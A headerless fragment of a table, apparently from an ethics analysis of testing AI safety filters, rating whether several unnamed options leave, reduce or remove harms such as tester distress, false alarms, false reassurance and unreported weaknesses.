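| Testing causes distress (testers and contractors) | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves, and secrecy may add to it | Leaves | Leaves |
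| A publication describes self-harm (vulnerable readers) | Leaves | Leaves, though a content warning may help | Removes | Reduces | Leaves |
| A false alarm (developers and ordinary users) | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves, and makes checking harder | Reduces, if the developer checks the result |
| False reassurance (people who rely on the filter) | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| A weakness stays open (possible victims) | Reduces, if the tester reports to the developer | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |
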